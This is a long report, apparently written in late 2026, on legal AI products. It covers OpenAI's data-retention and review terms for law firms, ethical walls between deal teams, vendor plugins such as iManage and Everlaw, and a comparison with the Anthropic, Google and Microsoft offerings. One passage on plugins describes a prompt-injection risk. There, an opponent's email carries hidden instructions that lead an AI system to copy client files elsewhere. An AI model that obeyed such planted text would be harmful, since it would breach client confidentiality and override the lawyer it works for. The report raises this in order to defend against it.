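OpenAI attached its privacy terms for law firms to Trusted Access, but it is unclear what made a firm eligible or whether ChatGPT Enterprise customers who have asked for access since November get the same terms as the first firms.

The programme keeps Astra for Law out of personal accounts, which lack a firm's contract and settings. It does not stop an associate from pasting a client's draft into an ordinary chatbot on her phone. Administrators could use OpenAI's workspace settings to limit access at first to a few teams whose clients have agreed to its use.

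### Zero data retention on the API

OpenAI offered eligible firms zero data retention on the API. OpenAI normally keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain the customer's prompts and the model's answers. Under zero data retention, it doesn't keep the prompts or answers once the model has responded, and its staff can't review them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In a guide, the Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, describes zero retention as generally more suitable for sensitive information. It also warns that a provider may keep abuse logs, which people may read, even when the model's own retention is set to zero. OpenAI's version excludes customer content from those logs, but a lawyer should ask other suppliers about both retention and abuse logs.

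The protection depends on which parts of the API a software company uses. If a company's diligence tool sends each contract to the model along with a question, OpenAI keeps no copy afterwards, apart from encrypted working data that may stay on its machines for up to 24 hours. If the tool first uploads the whole data room to OpenAI's file store, the contracts remain there until the company deletes them, even with zero data retention switched on. The same applies to saved conversations and to searchable indexes built from a company's files. A law firm that hears "zero data retention" from a software vendor therefore has to ask which features the product uses.

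It should also ask what the vendor stores, because the promise covers only OpenAI. A start-up that sends a client's contract to the API may keep the contract and the answer on its own servers for years. If the model calls an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, the standard behind the CourtListener connectors, that service's retention policy applies to whatever it receives. Even without any documents, a search for "hostile bid for a hospital software company" could reveal a secret.

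The one legal exception is that OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps the images it flags so that its staff can review and report them. Few law firms will encounter this, but a lawyer defending someone against charges involving such material could.

Both the customer and OpenAI can turn off zero retention. A customer's administrator can switch it off for a single project, perhaps to test a feature that needs storage, and the lawyers using that project might not notice. OpenAI can withdraw it from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice, and replace it with one of two arrangements. Under the first, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that people may read only if the law requires it. Under the second, which OpenAI may use to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its software flags as a possible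 breach of its rules. A lawyer defending an accused hacker might have to give the model the malicious code in the case, which is the kind of content that such software is meant to flag.

Anthropic has already made a change like this. It required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), though the company soon moved to soften the rule. AI companies want records because some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when someone splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts.

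OpenAI previewed its answer, Private Safety Processing, in August. Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Under zero data retention, the requests stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff can't read them, but the law firm or its vendor has to keep and secure a record it might not otherwise have had. An opponent in a lawsuit could also demand that record, so the firm would need to decide which parts are privileged.

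### Human review and stored chats

OpenAI also promised to exclude eligible firms' ChatGPT Enterprise use from human review by default, so its reviewers should not routinely read lawyers' questions about clients. Two ChatGPT users have brought a proposed class action over such reviews, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has tested the allegation yet, and it is not evidence about Enterprise accounts, but it explains why law firms would want the promise in writing.

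The phrase "by default" leaves room for exceptions. It is unclear what they are, or whether a firm would learn that a reviewer had read a chat. The promise also seems not to cover OpenAI engineers who work inside a firm, since they may see client files while building a tool rather than by reviewing chats. A firm has to control what they see through its contract with OpenAI and the access it gives each engineer.

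Spellbook, which sells contract software to lawyers, argues that confidentiality depends on whether an outsider can read a prompt, however rarely that happens. That standard is stricter than Rule 1.6, which requires reasonable efforts, and it would rule out most cloud software. Spellbook also warns that OpenAI holds the encryption keys, but business customers can control their own through Enterprise Key Management, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. A firm especially worried about outside access could make control of the keys a condition of using the product.

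Chats excluded from review are still stored. ChatGPT saves chats indefinitely unless the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's guidance for Enterprise customers. The firm can set chats to be deleted automatically, but only after 90 days or more. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them longer, according to its listing in Slack's app directory.

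OpenAI promised zero retention for the API, but the first firms used Astra for Law through ChatGPT and Codex, where OpenAI probably did keep data. Under the standard terms, a lawyer's chat about a client on 17 September would be kept until 16 December even with the shortest automatic limit, and possibly for another 30 days after that. The lawyer could delete it sooner. OpenAI may have agreed shorter periods with the selected firms, but it announced none.

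Some storage is useful because a partner may want to see what an associate asked and what the model answered, and a firm involved in a lawsuit may have a duty to preserve such records. OpenAI lets Enterprise customers export time-stamped chats and uploaded files for these purposes. With zero data retention, the firm or its software vendor has to keep the record instead.

### The 2025 order to preserve chats

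A court can also stop OpenAI from deleting chats on schedule. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, and most of those users had no connection to the lawsuit.

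OpenAI said in a statement of 5 June 2025, cited in the Illinois ARDC's guide, that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without zero data retention. It did not apply to the Enterprise and university versions of ChatGPT or to API customers with zero data retention. The order therefore covered a small law firm on the Team plan but not a large one on Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although it still had to keep some of what it had already saved.

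The preservation order did not cover Enterprise or API customers, but for different reasons. OpenAI does store Enterprise chats, and the judge left them out, but a judge in another case could include them. API customers with zero data retention have no old chats to preserve, so a court would have to order OpenAI to start keeping new ones, which is a much bigger demand. For a client whose main fear is a future lawsuit, the API arrangement is safer than ChatGPT Enterprise, even if OpenAI's staff never read anything in either.

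### Two bidders at one firm

The settings that keep client information from OpenAI don't keep it from other lawyers at the same firm. Suppose two investment funds, both clients of one law firm, want to buy Halden, the invented hospital software company from the diligence example. Each agrees that the firm may act for the other if separate teams do the work behind an ethical wall, which keeps each team out of the other's files. The first team discovers that Halden's biggest customer could leave after a sale and advises its client to bid no more than $410 million.

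A lawyer on the second team then asks ChatGPT what the firm knows about risks at Halden. If the software searches all the firm's files, it will find the first team's memo. Telling the model not to reveal the memo would be weak protection, because it might still suggest looking closely at the hospital contract, which would give the second fund the benefit of the first fund's work. The software therefore has to check the lawyer's permissions before it searches, so the model never receives the memo.

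Even then, information can leak in less obvious ways. If the second team saw a message that three results were hidden, it would learn that colleagues are working on Halden. A summary that the first team saved in a shared project might lack the restrictions on the original memo. A lawyer who moves from one team to another matter keeps her old chats unless somebody removes them. A firm that turns the first team's memo into a general checklist may also pass on the memo's contents.

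Clients' instructions add further limits. The first fund might ban AI from its deal, while the second allows it but insists that the data stay in Britain. The firm would have to attach these conditions to each matter, since the same lawyer may work under different ones on the same day. Some conditions are impossible to meet. For instance, OpenAI's API can store data in the United Kingdom but doesn't offer processing there, so the model would process the documents in another country.

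Someone also has to check that the wall works, and that person needs access to both teams' work. Owners of an Enterprise workspace can export all its chats and files, which here would include both teams' advice on what to bid. The firm should give that power to someone who works on neither deal, such as a lawyer in its general counsel's office.

Latham & Watkins is helping OpenAI with these problems. Riley described its role as advising on "governance design" for information permissions, ethical walls and client instructions. The design is still in progress, and OpenAI had not announced a finished ethical wall feature by early December 2026. It is unclear whether Latham's lawyers already use an early version.

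ChatGPT Enterprise has simpler controls. Administrators can sort users into groups and decide which groups may use particular apps, shared projects or web search. A firm could give each bidding team its own group and project, but it would have to update the groups whenever a lawyer joined or left a deal, and a mistake could give someone access to the wrong files. Document systems connected to ChatGPT have their own permissions, which may help keep the teams' files separate.

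Anthropic's customers face a similar problem. In Legal Futures' *The AI question law firms should answer before a client asks it* (2026), Vytenis Sakalas wrote that Claude Enterprise doesn't follow a firm's matter permissions and information barriers "unless someone builds that layer". His company sells such a layer, so he has an interest in stressing the gap, but his description is plausible because a general office product wouldn't normally include a record of which lawyers are on which deal.

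### The Canadian break-ins

In October 2026 hackers stole client files from Canadian law firms by calling lawyers, often through Microsoft Teams, and pretending to be their firm's IT staff. The callers talked the lawyers through dealing with a supposed software update or expired password. Bressler quoted a Globe and Mail report that at least seven employees at four leading firms gave the callers access. A source told the newspaper that the hackers took 31,000 files from one of the firms, McCarthy Tétrault. At another, Bennett Jones, the hackers reached reports on revenue from clients but not the document system.

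The report did not list an AI product as a cause, and none of OpenAI's promises about training, retention or human review would have stopped those calls. An intruder who takes over a lawyer's account can open anything the lawyer can. If the account includes ChatGPT, the intruder could also read the lawyer's saved chats, which may summarise a deal more clearly than the files do, and could ask the model to find the most valuable documents. A strict ethical wall would limit the theft to that lawyer's own matters, and a shorter retention period would leave fewer chats to steal.

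## The legal software connected to ChatGPT at and after the launch

A law firm keeps its contracts, evidence and time records in software from many companies. At the launch, OpenAI announced 26 plugins that connect ChatGPT to that software, all built by the vendors, Riley reported. Lawyers and legal engineers who don't work for the vendors contributed nine more plugins, which contain 47 skills.

A skill is a set of written instructions for a fairly narrow task. OpenAI had introduced plugins for Codex in March, and a plugin can contain skills, links to outside applications, or both, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026). A skill for reviewing confidentiality agreements, for instance, might tell the model to identify who is disclosing information, check how long the duty of confidentiality lasts and flag any clause that stops a client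 from hiring the other side's staff. A lawyer can read and correct these instructions, and should do so before relying on them, because a skill can become wrong when the law changes.

### Which vendors had a plugin

In *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) pointed out that OpenAI named only four of the vendors in its announcement. He asked the company for the full list and got no answer. Vendors then began emailing him about their plugins, and the day after the launch he published a list of 12 on his blog, LawSites. UniCourt, which sells court data, and iManage put out press releases over the next few days.

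The evidence for these plugins varies. OpenAI had its own web pages for six of them, while others rested on the vendor's word.

| Evidence in September 2026 | Products or vendors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had a page for the plugin | CourtListener, DeepJudge, Intapp Celeste, Ironclad Contracts, Laurel, LegalZoom |
| OpenAI named the vendor at the launch | Harvey, iManage, Legora, Thomson Reuters |
| The vendor announced the plugin | Clio's Vincent, Descrybe, Everlaw, Litera, NetDocuments, Relativity aiR, UniCourt |

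Riley's launch report also mentioned Relativity and Clio, so those two are a little more certain than the others in the table's last row. The table has 17 names, so it omits at least nine of the 26 partner plugins. UniCourt announced its plugin a day after the launch and may not be one of the 26.

### From the lawyer's question to the vendor's files

Suppose a bakery chain asks its lawyer whether it can leave a flour supply contract early. Her firm stores the contract, a later amendment and the related emails in iManage. An administrator has switched on the iManage plugin in ChatGPT Enterprise, and the lawyer signs in to iManage through ChatGPT. With most such connections, ChatGPT receives a temporary digital key that lets it act on her behalf, instead of her password.

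The model also receives a list of the plugin's functions. According to Legal Futures' *iManage to deliver governed AI-powered knowledge work in ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), a press release from iManage, the plugin can search for documents, read them, file them in the right matter and save new versions. The model chooses the search function and writes a short request for the flour contract and its amendments.

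*iManage Links Its Document Vault to ChatGPT Enterprise* (Blake, 2026) reported that the request goes to iManage through the Model Context Protocol. The CourtListener connectors and Relativity use the same standard, so a vendor that has built a connection for one assistant can reuse most of the work for another.

iManage applies the lawyer's existing permissions to the request. If she is on the wrong side of an ethical wall, the search shouldn't return the file. If she has access, the model gets a list of matching documents, asks for the text of the contract and the amendment, and writes its answer from them. It can then ask iManage to save her advice note. When she revises the note later, iManage keeps the earlier versions and the audit trail, which records who did what.

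Reading a file and changing one carry different risks. A wrong summary does no harm until somebody relies on it, but a note saved in the wrong client's matter breaches confidence as soon as that client's team can open it. OpenAI lets organisations require a person's approval before consequential actions, and has software that reviews requests to outside programs for unsafe or unauthorised steps. Lawyers particularly need the software review because they spend much of their time reading documents from opponents. An opponent's email could contain hidden instructions telling an AI system to copy a file elsewhere, and models sometimes follow them.

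Some connections send part of the task to another company's system. Clio, which sells practice-management software and the legal AI product Vincent, released a connector for Claude on 30 October. When a task in Claude needs legal analysis, the connector sends the relevant part to Clio, according to Releasebot's *Clio Release Notes* (2026). Clio's system does the analysis, using legal sources and any matter files the lawyer is allowed to see, and returns the result with its sources. Clio's plugin for Codex may work differently.

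This arrangement gives the lawyer access to sources that the general model lacks, but the first model has to select the relevant facts before anyone has done the legal analysis. In the example of the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, it might pass on the date of the judgment but omit the opponent's identity. The second system could then correctly apply the ordinary 30-day deadline to the facts it received, and the client would get the wrong date, supported by a good source. The lawyer would have to check both the facts the first model sent and the answer that came back.

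### Where the data sits afterwards

The original document stays in the vendor's system. Everlaw, whose software stores and searches evidence for lawsuits, says ChatGPT opens documents on demand and nobody has to export or copy them into another company's system. *Everlaw Brings Frontier AI Closer to the Evidence with ChatGPT Plugin* (Sullivan, 2026) adds that users and their agents see only what the user could see by logging in to Everlaw directly.

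That is an improvement on uploading a whole case file. But any text the model reads still has to be sent to OpenAI, and whatever it quotes stays in the lawyer's chat. The chat follows the firm's ChatGPT retention settings, regardless of the vendor's rule for the original. The Outlook link that Clio released for Vincent in November works the same way. The original email stays unchanged in Outlook, while the imported content follows Vincent's retention policy.

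The difference can matter at the end of a lawsuit, because courts often let the parties exchange trade secrets on condition that each side later destroys the other's documents. A firm could delete its Everlaw database and still have passages from those documents in dozens of saved chats. It would need to track which chats used the plugin, or have the lawyers on the case work in a separate project that it can delete as a whole.

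### What lawyers can do with the plugins

**Documents.** In iManage's example, a lawyer reviewing a contract uses the plugin to find the latest agreement, the amendments and the correspondence, then saves her work back to the matter. The plugin also draws on what iManage calls its Context Fabric, which links documents with records of how people have used them. In the flour example, it might find a similar supply dispute that a colleague handled two years ago. NetDocuments, iManage's main competitor, was vaguer, saying its plugin makes it easier to "discover and activate" NetDocuments in ChatGPT. A lawyer might use it to find the last signed version of a lease, but a firm would need to ask whether she could also save a new version.

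A lawyer who joins a case late can ask ChatGPT which Everlaw projects and binders she can access, then search the evidence for documents about a particular company or event. The answers link to their source documents. Sullivan wrote that Everlaw expected more sophisticated searches "as the integration expands", so the first version probably couldn't do everything the post described.

Relativity's link lets legal teams use ChatGPT Enterprise to set up new matters, arrange workspaces to suit their data, and manage access, according to Relativity's *Newsroom*. A litigation support manager could ask for a workspace for a new investigation and give six reviewers access to it without clicking through the settings. She would still want to check the names, since a wrong one would give an outsider access to the evidence.

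Relativity seems to have deliberately kept evidence review for its own products. When it connected its software to Microsoft Copilot in August, its president, Chris Brown, said the link "accelerates administration", while high-stakes legal work stayed with the company's own AI tools (Relativity, 2026). Relativity is also testing claiR, a conversational assistant for lawyers, with firms that include Skadden and Latham & Watkins, which is advising OpenAI on ethical walls.

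For legal research, lawyers can use Descrybe as well as the CourtListener plugin. Descrybe offers US primary law in a form designed for AI systems, and a lawyer could use it to check a model's citation against a second source. It was in ChatGPT by July, two months before the launch, according to LawSites' *Descrybe Brings Verified Legal Research to ChatGPT* (2026). Descrybe counts more than 300 million records, but that figure doesn't show whether it covers more law than OpenAI's 230 million web addresses.

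Vincent may add more, because Clio's library includes commentary as well as primary law, and commentary is one of the main gaps in OpenAI's index. The plugin brings Clio's legal content and the details of a lawyer's matter into Codex. A lawyer drafting a long memo there could ask how treatises explain a line of conflicting cases, if the plugin gives access to the commentary. LegalZoom sells legal documents and services to consumers and small businesses. Its plugin answers questions about LegalZoom and points people to its resources, so a shop owner might use it to find the right form for setting up a company.

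**Time and business records.** Laurel's plugin retrieves time entries and activities, so an associate who forgot to record her hours on Tuesday could ask what she worked on that day and then write the entry. The Intapp Celeste plugin can create and update records as well as retrieve them. Intapp's products hold much of what a firm knows about its clients, so a partner could use the plugin to look up a prospective client and open a new record.

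DeepJudge searches a firm's internal documents and retrieves the source text, which helps when a lawyer remembers that someone at the firm once wrote a memo on a particular clause. Litera's plugin answers questions about the firm's people, experience and relationships. A partner preparing a pitch to a hospital group could ask which colleagues have worked on hospital mergers and who already knows the group's general counsel.

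**Contracts.** Ironclad's plugin lets ChatGPT search a company's contracts and approval workflows in plain language. An in-house lawyer could ask which supplier agreements renew in the next 90 days, or which still need a signature. OpenAI's legal team knows Ironclad unusually well because Boehmig co-founded it.

### Thomson Reuters keeps its distance

Thomson Reuters took a more limited part in the launch. It was bringing matter information into ChatGPT from HighQ, a platform that law firms use to share files and manage projects with clients. A lawyer could ask ChatGPT what remains to be done before a deal closes and get an answer based on the deal's checklist. Thomson Reuters only previewed a connector for CoCounsel Legal, its own AI product.

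Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, said that "the value is not in connectivity alone" as AI products become easier to link. He said lawyers also need trusted content, information about the matter, tools made for legal work, and governance.

Hron was describing what Thomson Reuters sells, but some evidence supports him. Access to CourtListener seems to have added little to GPT-6 Astra's score on Legal Research Bench. But on the same benchmark, Astra for Law did much better than the general model without any Westlaw content, which suggests that a model maker can supply part of the missing value itself. A test of Astra for Law with and without CoCounsel would be better evidence, but nobody has published one.

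Despite his caution, Thomson Reuters still worked with model makers. In May Anthropic announced that Claude could connect to CoCounsel Legal, Westlaw and Practical Law, according to ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers*. Thomson Reuters was also becoming less dependent on model makers. On 24 August it launched its own language model, Thomson, and stressed that it fully owns and controls the model (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

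Thomson Reuters wants other software to connect to CoCounsel, too. *Everlaw and Thomson Reuters CoCounsel Legal Launch New Partnership* (Sullivan, 2026) announced on 1 September that Everlaw would link its evidence to CoCounsel. A litigator could then move between the facts of her case and the law on Westlaw without opening ChatGPT. If many vendors do the same, ChatGPT will be one of several places to do this work, and firms may choose between them based on the quality of the legal content.

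### Why vendors join, and what they risk

Vendors mostly said they were following their customers. Neil Araujo, iManage's chief executive, said customers want to pick the AI tools that suit them while keeping control of their most important knowledge. Kara Peterson, who runs Descrybe, said legal work was moving into AI workspaces and that her company's research had to move with it. Vendors also face competitive pressure. If NetDocuments worked in ChatGPT and iManage didn't, an iManage customer that had just bought ChatGPT for all its lawyers would have a reason to reconsider its document system.

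The shared protocol also makes it fairly easy for a company to connect its software. Relativity announced its Copilot link on 31 August and its ChatGPT link 17 days later.

The main risk to a vendor is that lawyers stop opening its software. Everlaw sells AI tools that answer questions about evidence and help with writing. A litigator who can ask ChatGPT the same questions may not want to pay for both, and Everlaw would then earn money only from storing and organising the documents. This hasn't visibly happened to any vendor yet, but the risk would explain why Relativity connected its administrative functions first.

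OpenAI could also build the same products that legal software vendors sell. Legal IT Insider took Boehmig's hiring in June as a sign that OpenAI meant to compete directly for a larger share of the legal AI market. Lider Legal expected OpenAI to open its product to existing legal software, because Boehmig had said that no company could do it alone. OpenAI did both, launching its own legal research product and the 26 plugins on the same day.

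A vendor's risk depends on what it owns. Clio's founder, Jack Newton, argued in City AM's *Clio founder* in April that companies selling a "thin wrapper" around an OpenAI or Anthropic model were in danger, but that Clio's data protected it. He has an interest in that argument, but it fits document systems well. A firm with millions of files in iManage, each with its own versions and access rules, can't easily move them, and OpenAI doesn't offer a replacement.

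Descrybe is more exposed to competition from OpenAI, because most of what it sells is an organised version of public law and the Astra for Law index covers much of the same material. Descrybe also reaches customers through ChatGPT and relies on OpenAI's models, which it has used to process more than 500 billion tokens in sorting and summarising legal texts. Processing 500 billion tokens would cost $5 million at GPT-6 Astra's input price, though Descrybe probably used cheaper models for much of the work. Its best defence may be its analysis of how cases cite one another, since OpenAI's index has no citator.

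### What had shipped by December 2026

CourtListener's plugin worked from the first day, and the other five plugins with OpenAI pages were probably available then too. Clio described Vincent as already available in Codex. Relativity's user documentation covered its interface for AI assistants by 25 September (Relativity, 2026). This is better evidence that the product was finished than the press release from eight days earlier.

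iManage's case is less clear. The headline of its release of 21 September used the future tense, "to deliver", but the text told customers that they could simply enable the plugin. Everlaw announced a plugin and expected to extend it. As of early December, it was unclear whether Thomson Reuters had released the CoCounsel Legal connector to customers.

Companies continued to connect their software to ChatGPT, including some outside the legal software business. In November, Arctera, whose software archives companies' records for compliance, connected those records to ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, according to IT Business Net's *Arctera Makes Enterprise Information Accessible Through ChatGPT Without Compromising Governance* (2026). An in-house lawyer investigating a complaint could use the connection to search for messages that are no longer in anyone's inbox.

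Nearly all the assurances about permissions come from the vendors. A firm can test them before it lets lawyers use a plugin on client work. It could create two test accounts with access to different matters, put a distinctive phrase in a document in each matter, and ask ChatGPT from each account to find the other matter's phrase. It could then remove one account's access to its matter and check whether ChatGPT can still open the document from that account.

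## Microsoft's October launch and the four companies' legal offerings compared

On 15 October 2026, four weeks after OpenAI launched Astra for Law, Microsoft released Copilot for Legal. It adds more than 20 legal skills to Word, where most lawyers already draft, and to Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks involving many files, which is similar to Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted Microsoft as the fourth big AI company to enter the legal market in five months, after Anthropic in May, Google in August and OpenAI in September. Businesses worldwide could use the skills from the first day if they already paid for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

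### What lawyers can do with Copilot for Legal

Microsoft had been testing the main tool, Legal Agent, since 30 April, when it became available in Word through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme (Chauhan, 2026). At first only US users could try it, but Microsoft opened the preview worldwide in mid-June (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent* sets out the steps of a contract review. The lawyer opens the contract in Word and attaches the playbook. Copilot breaks the playbook into topics, each with rules and example clauses, and shows her the rules so she can correct them. It then works through the contract one topic at a time and proposes a redline wherever the text breaks a rule. Copilot chooses the new wording and Word makes the edit, which preserves the formatting.

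It would be a mistake not to check the rules Copilot makes from a playbook. Suppose a retailer's playbook calls for 60 days to pay suppliers but allows 30 days for small ones. If Copilot turns this into a flat 60-day rule, it will redline the 30-day terms in every small supplier's contract. A lawyer who corrects the rule at the start won't have to reject the same redline in each contract.

Copilot can review a contract against a playbook, but not yet against a template or an earlier deal. It can use an earlier deal for drafting by turning the old contract into a template with blanks. When the lawyer changes a value such as the buyer's name, the new value appears everywhere. Other skills build a chronology of a case, list the deadlines in a set of contracts, or work out which terms remain in force after several amendments.

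Microsoft warns in *Copilot for Legal* that the product does not account for jurisdiction by default and may not draw on live legal databases. For example, an employer's lawyer might ask it to tighten a clause that stops departing staff from joining a competitor, in a contract governed by California law. Copilot could produce a neat redline without noting that California law makes nearly all such clauses void. The lawyer could prevent this by adding a California rule to the playbook or connecting a research service.

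Microsoft also tested the skills mainly in US English and acknowledges that results vary by language. *Microsoft Copilot for Legal* (Lamiroy, 2026) tells Belgian lawyers that the product fully supports French and Dutch. A Belgian firm should probably try it on old contracts before relying on that claim.

Lamiroy says there is no extra licence fee, but Microsoft charges for Cowork by use. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide* gives the pay-as-you-go price as one cent per credit. A 300-credit task would therefore cost $3, though it is unclear how many credits a typical legal task needs.

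The legal skills are on by default in the desktop version of Word. Cowork is off until an administrator enables it (schneider.im, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork*), and each user then has to add the legal plugin. A firm that wants to test the skills before its lawyers use them on client work should therefore start with Word.

### The early-access figures

Ambrogi reported, citing Microsoft, that more than 1,800 preview users had generated nearly 100,000 edits since April and kept about seven in ten. A firm could learn something from the share kept, because it reflects lawyers' choices on documents they were working on. Sullivan & Cromwell has published no such figure for its agreement analyzer.

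However, the average user generated only about 55 edits in five and a half months. One heavily negotiated contract can need that many, so many users may have tried the tool on just a few documents. The share of edits kept also doesn't show what Copilot missed. If it proposes ten good redlines but overlooks an unlimited indemnity, the lawyer may keep all ten and still have a dangerous contract. Microsoft didn't report how many edits lawyers had to add themselves.

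Lawyers may also have rejected some correct edits, for example because a client wanted to sign that afternoon. They may have kept other edits without much thought, since Copilot has a button that accepts every suggestion at once.

Microsoft's internal evaluations rated the edits above 90% for fluency, 95% for conciseness and 85% for relevance. These ratings don't measure whether an edit is legally correct, and Microsoft published no result on an independent legal benchmark. One of Microsoft's own lawyers, Aneesh Mehta, said a first review that might take him an hour can often take several minutes with the product.

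Microsoft named only one law firm, Clyde & Co, where adoption of Copilot was approaching 90%. The firm had spent a year introducing Copilot for everyday work, so the figure does not measure how many of its lawyers use the new legal skills.

### Anthropic's Claude for Legal

Anthropic started earliest of the four companies. Its first legal plugin, released before February's share falls, mainly served company legal departments. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), dated 12 May, announced more than 20 connectors and 12 plugins. LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) called the May release the company's biggest step yet into the legal market.

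Nine of the plugins each cover a practice area, such as employment, privacy or litigation. The other three are for law students, for legal clinics, and for finding skills that other people have written. Each plugin starts with questions about the user's playbook, house style and risk tolerance, and about who has to approve exceptions. The plugins are open source, so a firm can read and change the instructions.

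Claude also works inside Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint, and carries context from one to the next. A lawyer who has finished a redline in Word can ask for the covering email in Outlook without explaining the deal again. Claude can also remove internal comments, such as "client will accept $2 million", before a draft goes to the other side.

Anthropic didn't announce a legal index of its own. The connectors link to other companies' collections, some of which contain material that OpenAI's index lacks. Legal Data Hunter has more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions, and Trellis has rulings and filings from US state trial courts. The connector to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal draws on Westlaw, Practical Law's guidance, and KeyCite, a full citator. A firm would probably need to pay separately for some of these services.

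Anthropic said lawyers had become the most engaged users of Claude Cowork among office professions, but gave no numbers. It published no legal test results with the launch. Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, called the release a clear win for legal departments with tight budgets. She still expected specialist tools to keep a role, and compared the release to a Swiss army knife, which is "great until you need to slice a steak".

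### Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal

Google Cloud (2026) announced Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August as a preview, with Cleary, Freshfields, Weil, and Williams & Connolly as launch customers. It has skills for drafting briefs, checking citations, reviewing contracts and tracking new regulations. Another skill prepares motions to seal, in which a party asks a court to keep a document out of the public record. The software marks the sensitive passages, and a lawyer confirms them.

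Google's strongest promises were about confidentiality. It said that the connectors to a firm's document systems automatically carry over the firm's ethical walls, and that client data, prompts and outputs stay entirely within the firm's private cloud.

The first promise is plausible for files that stay in a system such as iManage. It is less clear what happens to a summary that a lawyer makes from those files and saves elsewhere. The second promise can't be literally true of every request, because a search in CourtListener or a question to Harvey has to leave the firm's cloud. A firm should ask Google what those requests contain.

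Google described the product's research as grounded in primary legal authority but announced no index or test results. The product seems to access that authority through connectors to CourtListener, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

### The four offerings side by side

The table compares what the companies announced at launch, with OpenAI's later change in access.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft |
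|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 12 May | 25 August | 17 September | 15 October |
| Who can use it | Claude Cowork users; administrators enable it for large organisations | Preview customers | Selected US firms; since 17 November any ChatGPT Enterprise customer can request access | Microsoft 365 Copilot business customers worldwide |
| Own legal index | None announced | None announced | Yes, US law | None announced |
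| Work inside Word | Yes | None announced | ChatGPT for Word; unclear whether it can run Astra for Law | Yes, built in |
| Published tests of the legal product | None | None | 54% on 200 research questions | Share of edits kept; internal ratings |
| Data terms | Connectors follow users' existing permissions | No training of base models on client data; data stays in the firm's private cloud | No training by default; zero data retention on the API for eligible firms | No training of the underlying models; processing inside Microsoft 365 |
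| Law firms named | Unclear | Cleary, Freshfields, Weil, Williams & Connolly | Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray, Cooley, Latham & Watkins, Wachtell | Clyde & Co |
| Partners | 22 companies with connectors | 11 connectors, 10 consultancies and other service firms | 26 vendor plugins | 25 companies |

A firm that mostly reviews and negotiates contracts has little reason to wait for OpenAI. If it already pays for Copilot, it can try Microsoft's skills now on deals it has closed and compare the redlines with its lawyers' own. This is realistic for small firms too, since Copilot has a business edition as well as an enterprise one. A firm that wants to use Astra for Law directly has to request access through ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI said that API customers such as Harvey and Legora would be able to build Astra for Law into their own products, but it is unclear whether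 any had done so by early December.

Without outside sources, Microsoft's offering is the weakest of the four for legal research. Its skills for comparing jurisdictions and looking for regulatory gaps need current law, which the lawyer has to supply through a partner such as Bloomberg Law or Descrybe, a web search, or attached sources. The other three are harder to rank. Only OpenAI has a published research score for its legal product, but leading Claude and Gemini models did about as well on similar questions from Vals AI when they had web search and CourtListener, which Anthropic and Google both offer to lawyers. Vals AI did not test Claude for Legal or Gemini Enterprise for Legal.

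The table leaves out some details of the data terms. Cowork ran on Anthropic's models when Microsoft made it generally available in June, and Lamiroy writes that it now chooses among several models, including Claude models, for each part of a task. If a client restricts which AI companies may process its files, its lawyers need to know which model Cowork will use. Anthropic's own customers should check how long it keeps their data, because its retention rule for some models changed during the year.

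### How similar the four really are

Ambrogi wrote that all four offerings follow "essentially the same model": legal skills or agents, connections to the products lawyers already use, and a promise that lawyers can do more without leaving the platform. The partner lists support his view, since Everlaw, Harvey, iManage, NetDocuments, Relativity and Thomson Reuters appear on all four. Ten of the 11 companies that Google connected to had already connected to Claude. The exception, LexisNexis (2026), had already put its Protégé assistant into Microsoft 365 Copilot by June. Eudia, which worked with OpenAI on government legal teams, is also a Google partner.

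But two companies can list the same partner and have very different connections to it. Claude connects to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and through it to Westlaw and KeyCite. At OpenAI's launch, the only Thomson Reuters product ChatGPT connected to was HighQ, which is also the one on Microsoft's list. Claude's connection would be much more useful to a litigator checking whether a case is still good law.

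Announced connections can also take months to arrive. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026) included links to outside tools such as Claude in the August releases, three months after Anthropic's announcement.

OpenAI's index is the best argument against Ambrogi's view. OpenAI built its own collection and adjusted its search for legal questions, while the other three companies rely on collections built by others. Its engineers have also built custom tools with a few firms. Still, the index takes its case law from CourtListener, which Claude and Gemini can also search. The access restrictions that set OpenAI apart in September were also looser by November.

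Ambrogi seems mostly right, especially about contract work. A firm choosing between the four offerings will probably learn more by checking which software it already pays for and what each connector can do than by comparing the number of skills or partners.

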